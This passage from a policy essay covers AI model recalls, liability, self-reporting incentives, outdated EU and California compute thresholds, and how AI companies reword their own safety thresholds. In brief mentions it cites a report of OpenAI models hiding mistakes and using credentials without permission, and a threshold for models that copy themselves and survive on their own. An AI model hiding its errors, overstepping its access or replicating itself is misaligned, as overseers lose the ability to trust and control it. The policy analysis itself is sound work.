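US federal law has no comparable recall process for AI models in general, but it has strong recall laws for particular products. A carmaker that determines that its vehicles have a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over its Autopilot driver-assistance system and carried out the recall with a software update, so most owners didn't have to visit a workshop. A recall by software update could also work for a hosted AI model, but laws written for cars or toys don't easily fit a chatbot that people use through a website.

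Other agencies can act in particular cases. In 2023 a Federal Trade Commission settlement barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there's an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it doesn't give the state the power to recall models.

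In June the federal government therefore used export controls. Because these regulate who may receive a technology, the order banned foreigners, although an American could have used the same jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with transparent rules, based on technical facts. Anthropic had obvious reasons to complain about the order, but its criticism seems right. Under a better process, the government would have to state the danger and consider narrower remedies, and it could still order a short emergency pause.

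### When copies have already spread

OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update only because it held every copy. A commentator at the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open model in the same way.

A warning is still worth sending, though it helps with accidents much more than with deliberate misuse. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and ten of them want to use it for attacks. The developer publishes a safer version and persuades 95% of the honest users to switch. Accidents become much rarer because only about 500 honest users still have the dangerous version. But all ten attackers still have it.

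The developer can also ask websites to take down the old version. This works best in the first hours, before many people have copied it or made modified versions. Cloud companies that run the model for customers can stop offering it or add their own filters. This matters most for very large models, which few people own enough hardware to run. These measures cannot stop a determined group from running a copy on its own machines.

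After that, the remaining measures protect the likely targets. If the model is good at finding software flaws, its developer can use it to find and report them before attackers do. If the danger is biological, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders more carefully. These defenses also help against other models, but they take time, and nobody can patch every old computer.

European law makes some allowance for this difficulty. The July amendments ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, including general systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. If users get around the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether it was open-source. This is sensible because a law can't require the impossible, but a developer that gives up control of its model may then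 have less to do when something goes wrong. The stronger duty should apply before release. A developer could first run a model on its own servers for several months, then publish the weights only if no serious problem appears.

### Who pays for an honest error

A developer can do careful work and still release a dangerous system. Whether the developer deserves blame depends on what it could reasonably have known, while its duty to fix the system depends mostly on whether it still can. Who should pay when somebody gets hurt is a separate question.

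The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person generally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Damage can include medically recognized psychological harm, which might matter in a case like GPT-4o's. The directive doesn't cover a business's lost income, so it wouldn't help a company that lost work when Fable 5 went offline.

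Under the *state-of-knowledge defence*, also called the development risk defence, a maker escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time wasn't good enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so it depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company knew. The defence would be weak for the gap in Anthropic's biological filters, because comparing the traffic with the filters' records could have revealed it. It would be much stronger for a dangerous model behaviour that stayed hidden from every test then in existence.

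Under the old law, from 1985, the defence depended on what anyone could have discovered when the product went into circulation. The new directive also counts any later period in which the maker still controls the product, for example because it can update the software. Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in January 2027 with a defect that nobody can yet detect, and in June researchers publish a test that reveals it. The defence would probably work for an injury in March but not for one in September, because by then the developer could have run the test and fixed the model.

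A maker also can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after release, if the cause was one of its own updates or its failure to provide an update needed for safety. It is less clear how much control a developer has over weights that anyone can download. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

The argument for the defence is that developers can't prevent harms nobody could foresee, insurers can't easily price them, and some useful products might never reach the market without it. But the injured person still bears the harm, and the developer chose to release the product and earned money from it. Even good tests can't rule out many dangers in AI, so the defence could apply to some of the worst unforeseen harms. Leading AI developers also do much of the research that determines what anyone can discover. Although a single company gains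 nothing by avoiding a known test, the industry as a whole may gain if nobody develops a better one.

EU countries can, within limits, disallow the defence, so the same accident could lead to compensation in one country but not another. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes growing interest in the US in making AI companies pay for harm even when they were not careless. He warns that this might not work, could discourage open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business, presumably because they would want more control over uses that could make them liable.

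### Protecting developers who report their own mistakes

The people who first learn about a faulty risk judgment usually work for the company that made it. If reporting it brings a large fine, the company has a reason to stay quiet. Suppose the fine is $100 million and there is a 10% chance that anyone else will discover the problem. Staying quiet has an expected cost of $10 million, so reporting is cheaper only if the fine for companies that report themselves is below $10 million, a cut of more than 90%. If the chance of discovery were 60%, any cut above 40% would be enough. Reporting can also bring lawsuits and lose customers, so the cut might have to be larger unless there is an extra penalty for hiding the problem.

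Aviation uses this kind of protection. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Under a milder US rule for consumer products, a company that reports a hazard and starts a recall within 20 working days can avoid a preliminary finding that its product was defective.

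Protected reporting suits AI less well than aviation. Thousands of pilots can report small errors before any of them causes a crash, whereas only a few companies build the most capable models, and each knows that a report could affect a product worth billions. Complete immunity would also weaken the incentive to be careful, and companies could exploit it by confessing just before a journalist published the story. Some companies report without any protection, though outsiders can't see what they choose to leave out. Anthropic published the gap in its filters, and International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) describes a formal process that OpenAI introduced for investigating and publicly reporting worrying behavior by its models.

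The best compromise is probably to reduce fines for prompt, complete reports of honest mistakes, while keeping the duties to fix the problem and compensate anyone it injured. Companies that concealed a problem, or ignored an earlier warning about it, should get no reduction. The duty to compensate will still discourage some reports. Under the EU directive, a court can consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, but US federal courts generally don't allow a later safety improvement as evidence that the original product was defective. The US rule reduces the legal risk of fixing a problem, though it doesn't necessarily protect the internal report that explains what went wrong.

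Regulators can also make silence riskier, for example by paying or protecting employees and outside researchers who report problems. This reduces the discount regulators need to offer. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a program for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks. But those reports go to Anthropic, so they put little pressure on the company to tell anyone else. If the researchers could also send serious findings to a regulator, Anthropic would have to assume that the regulator might already know.

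## Outdated categories in law and why they persist

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and registers it with the EU as not high-risk. A regulator can correct this by moving the software to the right category. Now suppose every company classifies its systems correctly, but the law's list of high-risk uses leaves out a dangerous new one. A regulator checking individual systems will find no mistakes, because the problem is in the list. Fixing the list means changing the law, and laws tend to change slowly even when most experts agree they are out of date.

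### Systems in the wrong category

The EU AI Act lists its high-risk uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Under Article 6, a system on the list still escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company that provides the system makes this judgment itself. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, at least one of these conditions must hold:

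- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
- It only prepares for an assessment on the list.

A program that converts CVs into a standard layout would probably meet the first condition, but one that scores applicants probably wouldn't meet any of them. A listed system that profiles people is also always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about people, such as how well they will work.

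The company must write down its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database, and show its assessment to national authorities on request. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept these duties but reduced the information companies must register.

An authority that has sufficient reason to think the company misclassified its system must evaluate the system under Article 80. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority orders the company to comply by a deadline. The company faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Article 80 provides no fine for an honest mistake that the company fixes on time.

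This seems like a reasonable way to treat honest errors, but it depends on somebody noticing them. Authorities can search the database for suspicious entries, but the shorter registrations will give them less information. They also have little to enforce until the postponed rules start to apply to these uses in December 2027.

### How the EU can change its categories

The European Commission can change Annex III by a *delegated act*, a rule that the legislature has empowered it to make. Under Article 7, it can add a use only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven factors, such as how many people the system could harm, whether they can opt out, and how reversible the outcome is.

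The first condition seriously limits what the Commission can add. A companion chatbot that encourages delusions doesn't obviously belong to any of the eight areas, so the Commission probably couldn't add it, however strong the evidence. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, would have to amend the Act.

To remove a use, the Commission must find that it "no longer poses any significant risks" and that removing it doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. The words "no longer" suit a use that has become safer, but they are awkward for one that was never dangerous and that the legislature listed by mistake, although the Commission could probably remove it anyway.

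Delegated acts are faster than new laws, but Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each one, and either can extend that by another three. It's also unclear whether the Commission can use Article 7 yet, because the amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains it.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need changing. Its reports on whether to add or extend whole areas in Annex III are due only every four years, starting in August 2028. Neither review expressly covers the Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models. Article 51 requires the Commission to update that threshold "when necessary", but sets no deadline for deciding whether an update is necessary.

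The 2026 amendments, which took effect on July 27 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, did not change these procedures. They did narrow the category of "safety component", which can make AI in a regulated product high-risk. It now excludes systems used only for things like convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people. But the summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, lists the main changes as new deadlines, clearer powers for regulators and measures for legal clarity. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time.

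### Why some laws count computing operations

Some laws decide which AI models need extra scrutiny by how many arithmetic operations were used to train them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Commission's copy of the text, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still had that figure as of July 27, 2026. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶, ten times as many. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

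A developer can estimate the number before training begins. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. With 200 billion parameters it needs 1.8 × 10²⁵ and is over.

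Compute thresholds are appealing largely because training compute can be calculated in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute is objective and measurable and lets governments step in early, whereas tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers that nobody has thought of. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a government can also require a risk assessment before training starts. When the thresholds first appeared, they also tracked capability fairly well. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes a period when a few very long computations, run by a few large laboratories, defined the state of the art.

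### How the link to capability weakens

Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 7.4 × 10²⁴ three years later. The requirement would fall from above both thresholds to below both, though the ability would be no less dangerous.

*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, saves more computing. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes an explanatory passage of the AI Act that counts the computing used for initial training, for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). So the computing used to generate the large model's answers probably counts toward the small model's total.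 But the passage doesn't mention the computing used to train the large model, which could be much greater.

Fine-tuning and other later training can add a lot of ability with very little computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for initial training. Both the EU and California count this computing toward a model's total, but an extra 1% rarely moves a model across a threshold.

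Finally, a model can do more computing when people use it, by reasoning at length or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does this extra computing. Neither the EU's threshold nor California's counts computing done during use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that models built to reason at length may escape the EU's threshold unless regulators stretch the meaning of "training" quite far.

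### Two models on the wrong sides of the line

Suppose model A has 200 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. It is an older design that answers immediately and gains little from extra time. Model B has only 50 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, but its developer distilled it from a much larger model and taught it to reason at length. If B's extra computing during use replaces 99% of the training, as in Ansari's illustration, the two compare like this:

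| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Does the EU presume a systemic risk? | Yes | No |
| Does SB 53 cover it? | No | No |
| Training an immediate-answer model would need to match it | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |

B is 25 times ahead of A by the last measure, yet the EU's presumption covers only A. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to include B also includes A, and raising it to 10²⁶ would exclude both. A much lower threshold would also cover many harmless systems. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing needed for various harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary work such as detecting spam and predicting protein structures. It concluded that simply adjusting limits to block small dangerous models would significantly disrupt legitimate uses.

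The EU has other ways to classify these two models. B counts as a systemic risk if suitable tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate it. A's developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission designates a model under Article 52, the developer can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. However, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) observes, compute is the most concrete of the EU's criteria. B's developer would have to decide that its own model meets a much vaguer one, or the Commission would have to identify B without a numerical threshold.

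Even "high-impact capabilities" does not quite measure risk. The Act defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that, read alone, this definition would cover any leading model, even one with nearly perfect safeguards. Conversely, a model can stop meeting the definition when better ones appear, even though it remains just as dangerous.

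*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computing and computing during use. With equal weights, a hundred times more computing per answer would make up for a hundred times less training. This would rank A and B correctly, but the amount of computing during use depends on the customer and can change from one request to the next. A developer couldn't calculate the measure reliably before training, so it would lose one of the main advantages of counting operations.

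### Thresholds as a first filter

These problems are a good reason not to rely on training compute alone, but they don't justify dropping it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and proposes using it to decide which models need a closer look, not which ones may go ahead. Ansari likewise thinks it is useful as a first screen. If the screen catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork and tests, but without it regulators would have to look for dangerous models among thousands of ordinary ones.

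A threshold that catches too many models also stops being useful, because the regulator has less time for each. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. So the same threshold can be too low for ordinary large models and too high for small, efficient ones.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consult academics, companies and others, consider similar thresholds elsewhere, and then send recommendations to the Legislature.

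The department must also aim for definitions that developers can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify. These aims are sensible, but they favor counting training operations over testing what a model can do. The definition is also meant to keep up with the "frontier" of AI development. If the state raised its threshold to 10²⁷ operations as models grew, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would leave the category without becoming any safer. According to the law's own findings, models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

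The department can only advise. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer through rulemaking, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025. By September, another Assembly analysis described only guidance to the Legislature. Elected lawmakers therefore keep control over who has to obey the law, but an outdated definition stays in force until they change it.

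### How categories get locked in

*Lock-in* is when a category or rule persists after the reasons for it have failed, because it has become hard to change. The EU's computing threshold may be an early case. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. It had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold is only a few years old, so the lack of an update could still be ordinary delay. But several things make such categories harder to change as they age.

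One reason outdated legal categories persist is that companies that have already paid to comply with them would have to pay again to switch. Suppose a company has set up its records and staff training for the old category, and following those rules costs it €100,000 a year. A better category would cut that to €50,000, but switching would cost €1 million. The company would need 20 years to recover the cost of the change, so it has good reason to oppose the better rule. The money it spent preparing for the old category doesn't affect this calculation, because the company can't recover it under either rule.

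Technical standards also help outdated categories persist. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and standards bodies work out what a company has to do in practice. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. These standards have taken longer to write than the EU planned. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, by 16 months for the uses in Annex III, citing late standards, late guidance and national authorities that weren't ready. Redrawing a category could require new standards and cause another delay.

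Jurisdictions also copy one another. California law uses the 10²⁶ threshold even though the executive order that had used it is no longer in force, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes the threshold as a standard for additional scrutiny. Shared numbers simplify compliance for companies that operate in several places. However, matching laws can look like independent evidence that the number is right, when the drafters may only have read each other's work. SB 53 strengthens the tendency to copy by directing the department to align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. If each government waits for another to change the number first, they can all keep one that none of them would choose today.

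*Grandfathering*, the exemption of existing systems from later rules, creates a group that can gain directly from the old arrangement. Article 111 of the AI Act gives some systems a permanent exemption and others only extra time:

| System already on the market | Before | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
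| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | By August 2, 2030 |
| Parts of certain large EU government databases | August 2, 2027 | By December 31, 2030 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | By August 2, 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video (marking duty only) | August 2, 2026 | By December 2, 2026 |

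The exemption in the first two rows can also cover units sold after the cutoff. The European Parliament and Council explain that if a company has lawfully sold even one unit by the cutoff, it can keep selling other units of the same type and model. A company could sell one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 and go on selling that version for years. A competitor that launched in January 2028 would have to meet the full requirements from the start.

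The exemption also discourages improvements. If the older software turned out to treat some applicants unfairly, a major redesign would end its exemption, so the company might prefer a small patch or no change. The extra time for general-purpose models seems better, since it gives developers two years to adapt without rewarding them for leaving a model unchanged.

Finally, some groups benefit from an outdated category and will defend it. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks welcomed the postponement of the high-risk rules. Banks have a stake in these rules because they cover systems that score people's creditworthiness. Banks can want more time to prepare without wanting to keep a bad category, but this kind of interest makes change harder. A bank knows what a rule will cost it and can pay people to lobby against it, while a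 loan applicant whom a faulty system wrongly rejects may never learn which category the system was in.

### The chemicals exempted in 1976

The US Toxic Substances Control Act shows how long these effects can last. When Congress passed it in 1976, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commercial use. Companies could keep selling them without a safety review, while the maker of a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before production. Whether a chemical counted as "existing" depended on dates, not toxicity.

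The EPA could regulate existing chemicals, but the conditions were hard to meet. To order tests, it generally needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, and evidence of danger was hard to get without tests. To restrict a chemical, it had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately. Over the next 40 years, it used its main power to restrict only a handful of existing chemicals.

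The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how demanding these conditions were. The agency spent about ten years building its case and in 1989 banned most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. Two years later, a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. After that, the EPA largely stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under the law.

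Congress reformed the law in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement, made it easier to order tests, and told the EPA to judge whether a risk was unreasonable without considering costs. It also required the agency to work through existing chemicals, with deadlines for each stage. The EPA missed most of the deadlines for its first ten evaluations. In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt to ban asbestos, it banned chrysotile, the only type that companies still imported, and gave some users up to 12 years to stop. In 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider parts of the ban, then dropped that plan within weeks.

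Grandfathering contributed to this delay, but the burden of proof and the court's decision probably mattered more for asbestos. Its use had also already collapsed by 2024, largely because companies feared lawsuits. Still, the exemption left it to the EPA to build a case against an old chemical, whereas a company with a new one had to wait for the EPA.

Leading AI models are less likely to cause this problem, because developers replace them every few months and the exempt ones soon go out of use. Hiring and credit software can stay in service much longer. The EU has also avoided the worst feature of the 1976 law, since EU authorities can still act against an exempt system that presents a risk. But they would have to find the danger themselves, without the documentation that the high-risk rules require.

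### The case for legal certainty

*Legal certainty* is the principle that people should be able to know the rules in advance and plan around them. A developer that spends a year preparing a model for one set of rules has a fair complaint if those rules change the week before release. Legal certainty also protects companies from officials who might change a category to punish a firm they dislike. It matters more to small companies than to large ones, which can afford lawyers to follow every amendment.

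The EU cited legal certainty as a reason to have standards and guidance ready before the new dates. But the amendments came out on July 24, 2026, nine days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The late change was a relief for companies that weren't ready, but rather unfair to those that had paid to be ready on time.

Legal certainty is a good argument against sudden or retroactive changes, but a weaker one against change in general. Tax thresholds that rise with inflation change every year, and people plan around them without much trouble. The EU's computing threshold would probably be easier to plan around if it changed on a fixed date, after a published review and with six months' notice. At present, the Commission has a duty to update it but no set schedule for doing so.

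### Comparing the remedies

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Old categories usually stay in force by default, but under a sunset clause their supporters have to persuade lawmakers to keep them. A useful rule can also lapse because lawmakers are busy or deadlocked. In July 2023, a US program that required chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorism expired despite broad support because Congress failed to renew it. For AI, a sunset clause would suit a narrow exemption better than a whole safety law. The EU could, for example, end the exemption for old hiring software in 2032 instead of letting it continue indefinitely.

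Delegated powers let a regulator change a category without waiting for a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favors them for computing thresholds because new training methods would soon make any fixed number obsolete. But officials or lobbyists could redraw the category with less public debate, a risk the EU limits by letting Parliament and the Council object. Delegated powers also do little if the regulator doesn't use them. The EPA had authority over existing chemicals for decades, and the Commission already has the power to change its computing threshold.

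*Planned adaptation* adds a schedule and a search for better evidence. In a 2010 survey of US safety rules, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term for programs that both produce new knowledge about a risk and revise their rules in response. They found few examples. US air pollution rules come close. The EPA must review its limits every five years with advice from independent scientists. Between 1997 and 2024, it lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic meter to 12 and then to 9. The reviews often run late, but the schedule forces the agency to keep returning to its limits.

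SB 53 has the schedule but doesn't require the state to run tests or fund research, and nothing changes unless the Legislature acts. A stronger version would have the state compare the models just above and just below the threshold each year. If many of the models below it were more dangerous than those above it, the department would have direct evidence that the category was failing.

Lawmakers can also define categories by what a system can do or the harm it could cause. A rule for any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon would classify models A and B correctly however their developers trained them. Such a category needs fewer updates because it describes the danger directly. But a developer can't apply it until there is a model to test, and the tests can miss abilities or produce different results for different evaluators. Companies could also more easily dispute whether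 the rule applies to their models.

Governments would probably do best to keep a computing threshold for light duties, such as notifying the regulator before training, and use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which models need stricter safeguards. The regulator should be able to change the threshold and should decide on a fixed date each year whether to do so. The EU could achieve most of this by adding the threshold to the yearly review in Article 112 and requiring the Commission to publish its reasons whenever it leaves the threshold unchanged.

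## Telling an honest correction from a convenient change of the rules

Legislatures can take years to replace an outdated category, but an AI company can rewrite its own safety thresholds as soon as its board agrees. Anthropic amended its scaling policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those amendments reworded a threshold. Such a rewording is a redefinition, since it changes the standard without changing the models. It can fix a real mistake in the rule or let the company avoid the rule just before it applies, and the announcement may look the same in both cases.

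### The argument against moving a nearby threshold

The case against such changes goes roughly like this:

1. A commitment binds a company only if the company fixes the terms beforehand.
2. A company gains by loosening a threshold that its models are about to cross.
3. Outsiders can't see whether the company learned something new or found the rule inconvenient.
4. So a company shouldn't rewrite a threshold as its models come close to it.

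A promise means little if the person who made it can revise it at will, but a company can bind itself by setting in advance the conditions for changing it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, quotes advice that early voluntary commitments can include "escape clauses", for example in case a less careful rival gets close to building more capable models. Such a clause is fair only to people who know about it, and one reader objected that Anthropic employees had described the company's commitments in conversation without any such condition.

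Companies usually gain from looser thresholds, because crossing one can bring extra safeguards, delays and outside reviews. But they sometimes accept these burdens. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

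Outsiders can't read motives, and the people involved may not know their own. Someone who wants to release a model will probably find arguments for a looser threshold more convincing than usual, without being dishonest. But outsiders can check whether the stated reason for a change depends on anything new. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic's reason was that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by one of a few employees. That argument is reasonable, but it needed no new evidence and Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, so the timing of the change looks suspicious.

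### Rules written in ignorance

Even if the premises are mostly true, the conclusion is too strong, because a company often learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. By October 2024 the company believed this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't require those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. Keeping the old rule would have required effort on safeguards that Anthropic no longer thought the risk justified.

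Mowshowitz adds that if companies can never loosen their rules, they will never write strict ones. They will set thresholds high or leave them vague. He still thinks companies need much better reasons for changes than they now give, especially when a change responds to a pending event, and that they should sometimes keep a rule they have come to think is mistaken and accept the consequences. But he expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some way to ignore it.

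Mowshowitz seems right that a company should be able to move a threshold its models are close to reaching, but should have to show that it would have made the same change if none of them had been close.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is the clearest recent example. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lasted until May 26, when version 3.3 replaced it:

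| | February 2026 wording | May 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | "Significantly help threat actors" to make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons |
| Whom it helps | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
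| How much of the work | Not stated | The whole process, where the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists |
| Possible harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| Compared with what | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic wrote in the policy's list of changes that it had revised the threshold to track the threat more closely. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated two days after the change took effect, Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It said its earlier arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also show that they fell below the new one.

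Critics thought "clarification" was the wrong word for the change. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross and doubts that a lack of world-class specialists is the only barrier that matters. It argues that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists, and that many smaller obstacles add up. Another commentary, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, also considers the change a revision that raises the threshold. It questions Anthropic's decision not to run new evaluations, since Opus 4.8 had outscored the stronger Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons.

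The critics are right that this was a revision, but they overstate slightly in calling the new threshold "strictly harder". A model that could replace a top specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, but no deadlier, would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The fixed comparison with 2023 is also an improvement, because otherwise each new model might seem to add little to the one before it. However, a model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing any of its specialists could cross the old threshold but not the new one.

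That second situation may have arisen within three months. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors meaningful help with novel weapons. In August, as Constantin reported, the company said its models might provide "significant uplift" to the relevant actors but did not meet the new threshold. Those models may therefore have crossed the old threshold, though this isn't certain because it also required the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's claim that the wording made no difference may well have been true of the models it had assessed by May, but that doesn't show it was true of later ones.

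### Three versions of the automated-research threshold

Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research twice in 2026. All three versions involve progress at double some baseline rate, but the baseline changed:

| In force from | Baseline | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | A model could "compress two years" of that progress into one |
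| April 2 | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" |
| July 8 | Both the April baseline and the fastest extended rate seen without significant help from AI | As in April, but further acceleration now has to be likely |

The April change, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), also added another way to meet the threshold. Models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

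Anthropic explained that readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The wording was ambiguous, but Anthropic settled on the more lenient reading. Cotra's estimates suggest that a model could double researchers' productivity long before it doubled overall progress. Anthropic also described the edits slightly differently in two places. On its public updates page, it said they did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's own list of changes it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

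Anthropic made the July change because it thought the April wording handled one kind of case badly. Suppose AI capabilities had improved by at most 10 points a year, and would have slowed to 6 as the easy discoveries ran out, but with AI's help they improve by 12. This meets the April condition because it is double the 6 points expected without AI, but it fails the July condition because it is only 1.2 times the earlier record. Anthropic argued that the threshold should identify the start of runaway acceleration, and that AI which merely offsets a slowdown may not lead to it.

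That reasoning is sound for this purpose. Depending on AI to keep research moving might still warrant a warning, but it isn't the danger the threshold describes. The timing was bad, though, because the new wording took effect a week before the August report's coverage date, when the July models were already close to the threshold and, in METR's later view, had plausibly crossed it.

The best evidence that Anthropic wasn't simply escaping the threshold is that it declared the threshold met in November, under the strictest of the three wordings. It based that declaration on expected progress, and the April rewording had made this easier by adding the phrase "observe or expect". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the declaration, said the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true,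 because the system card's statement is about a single model and the declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened commitments because of what competitors might do:

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | April 2025: OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
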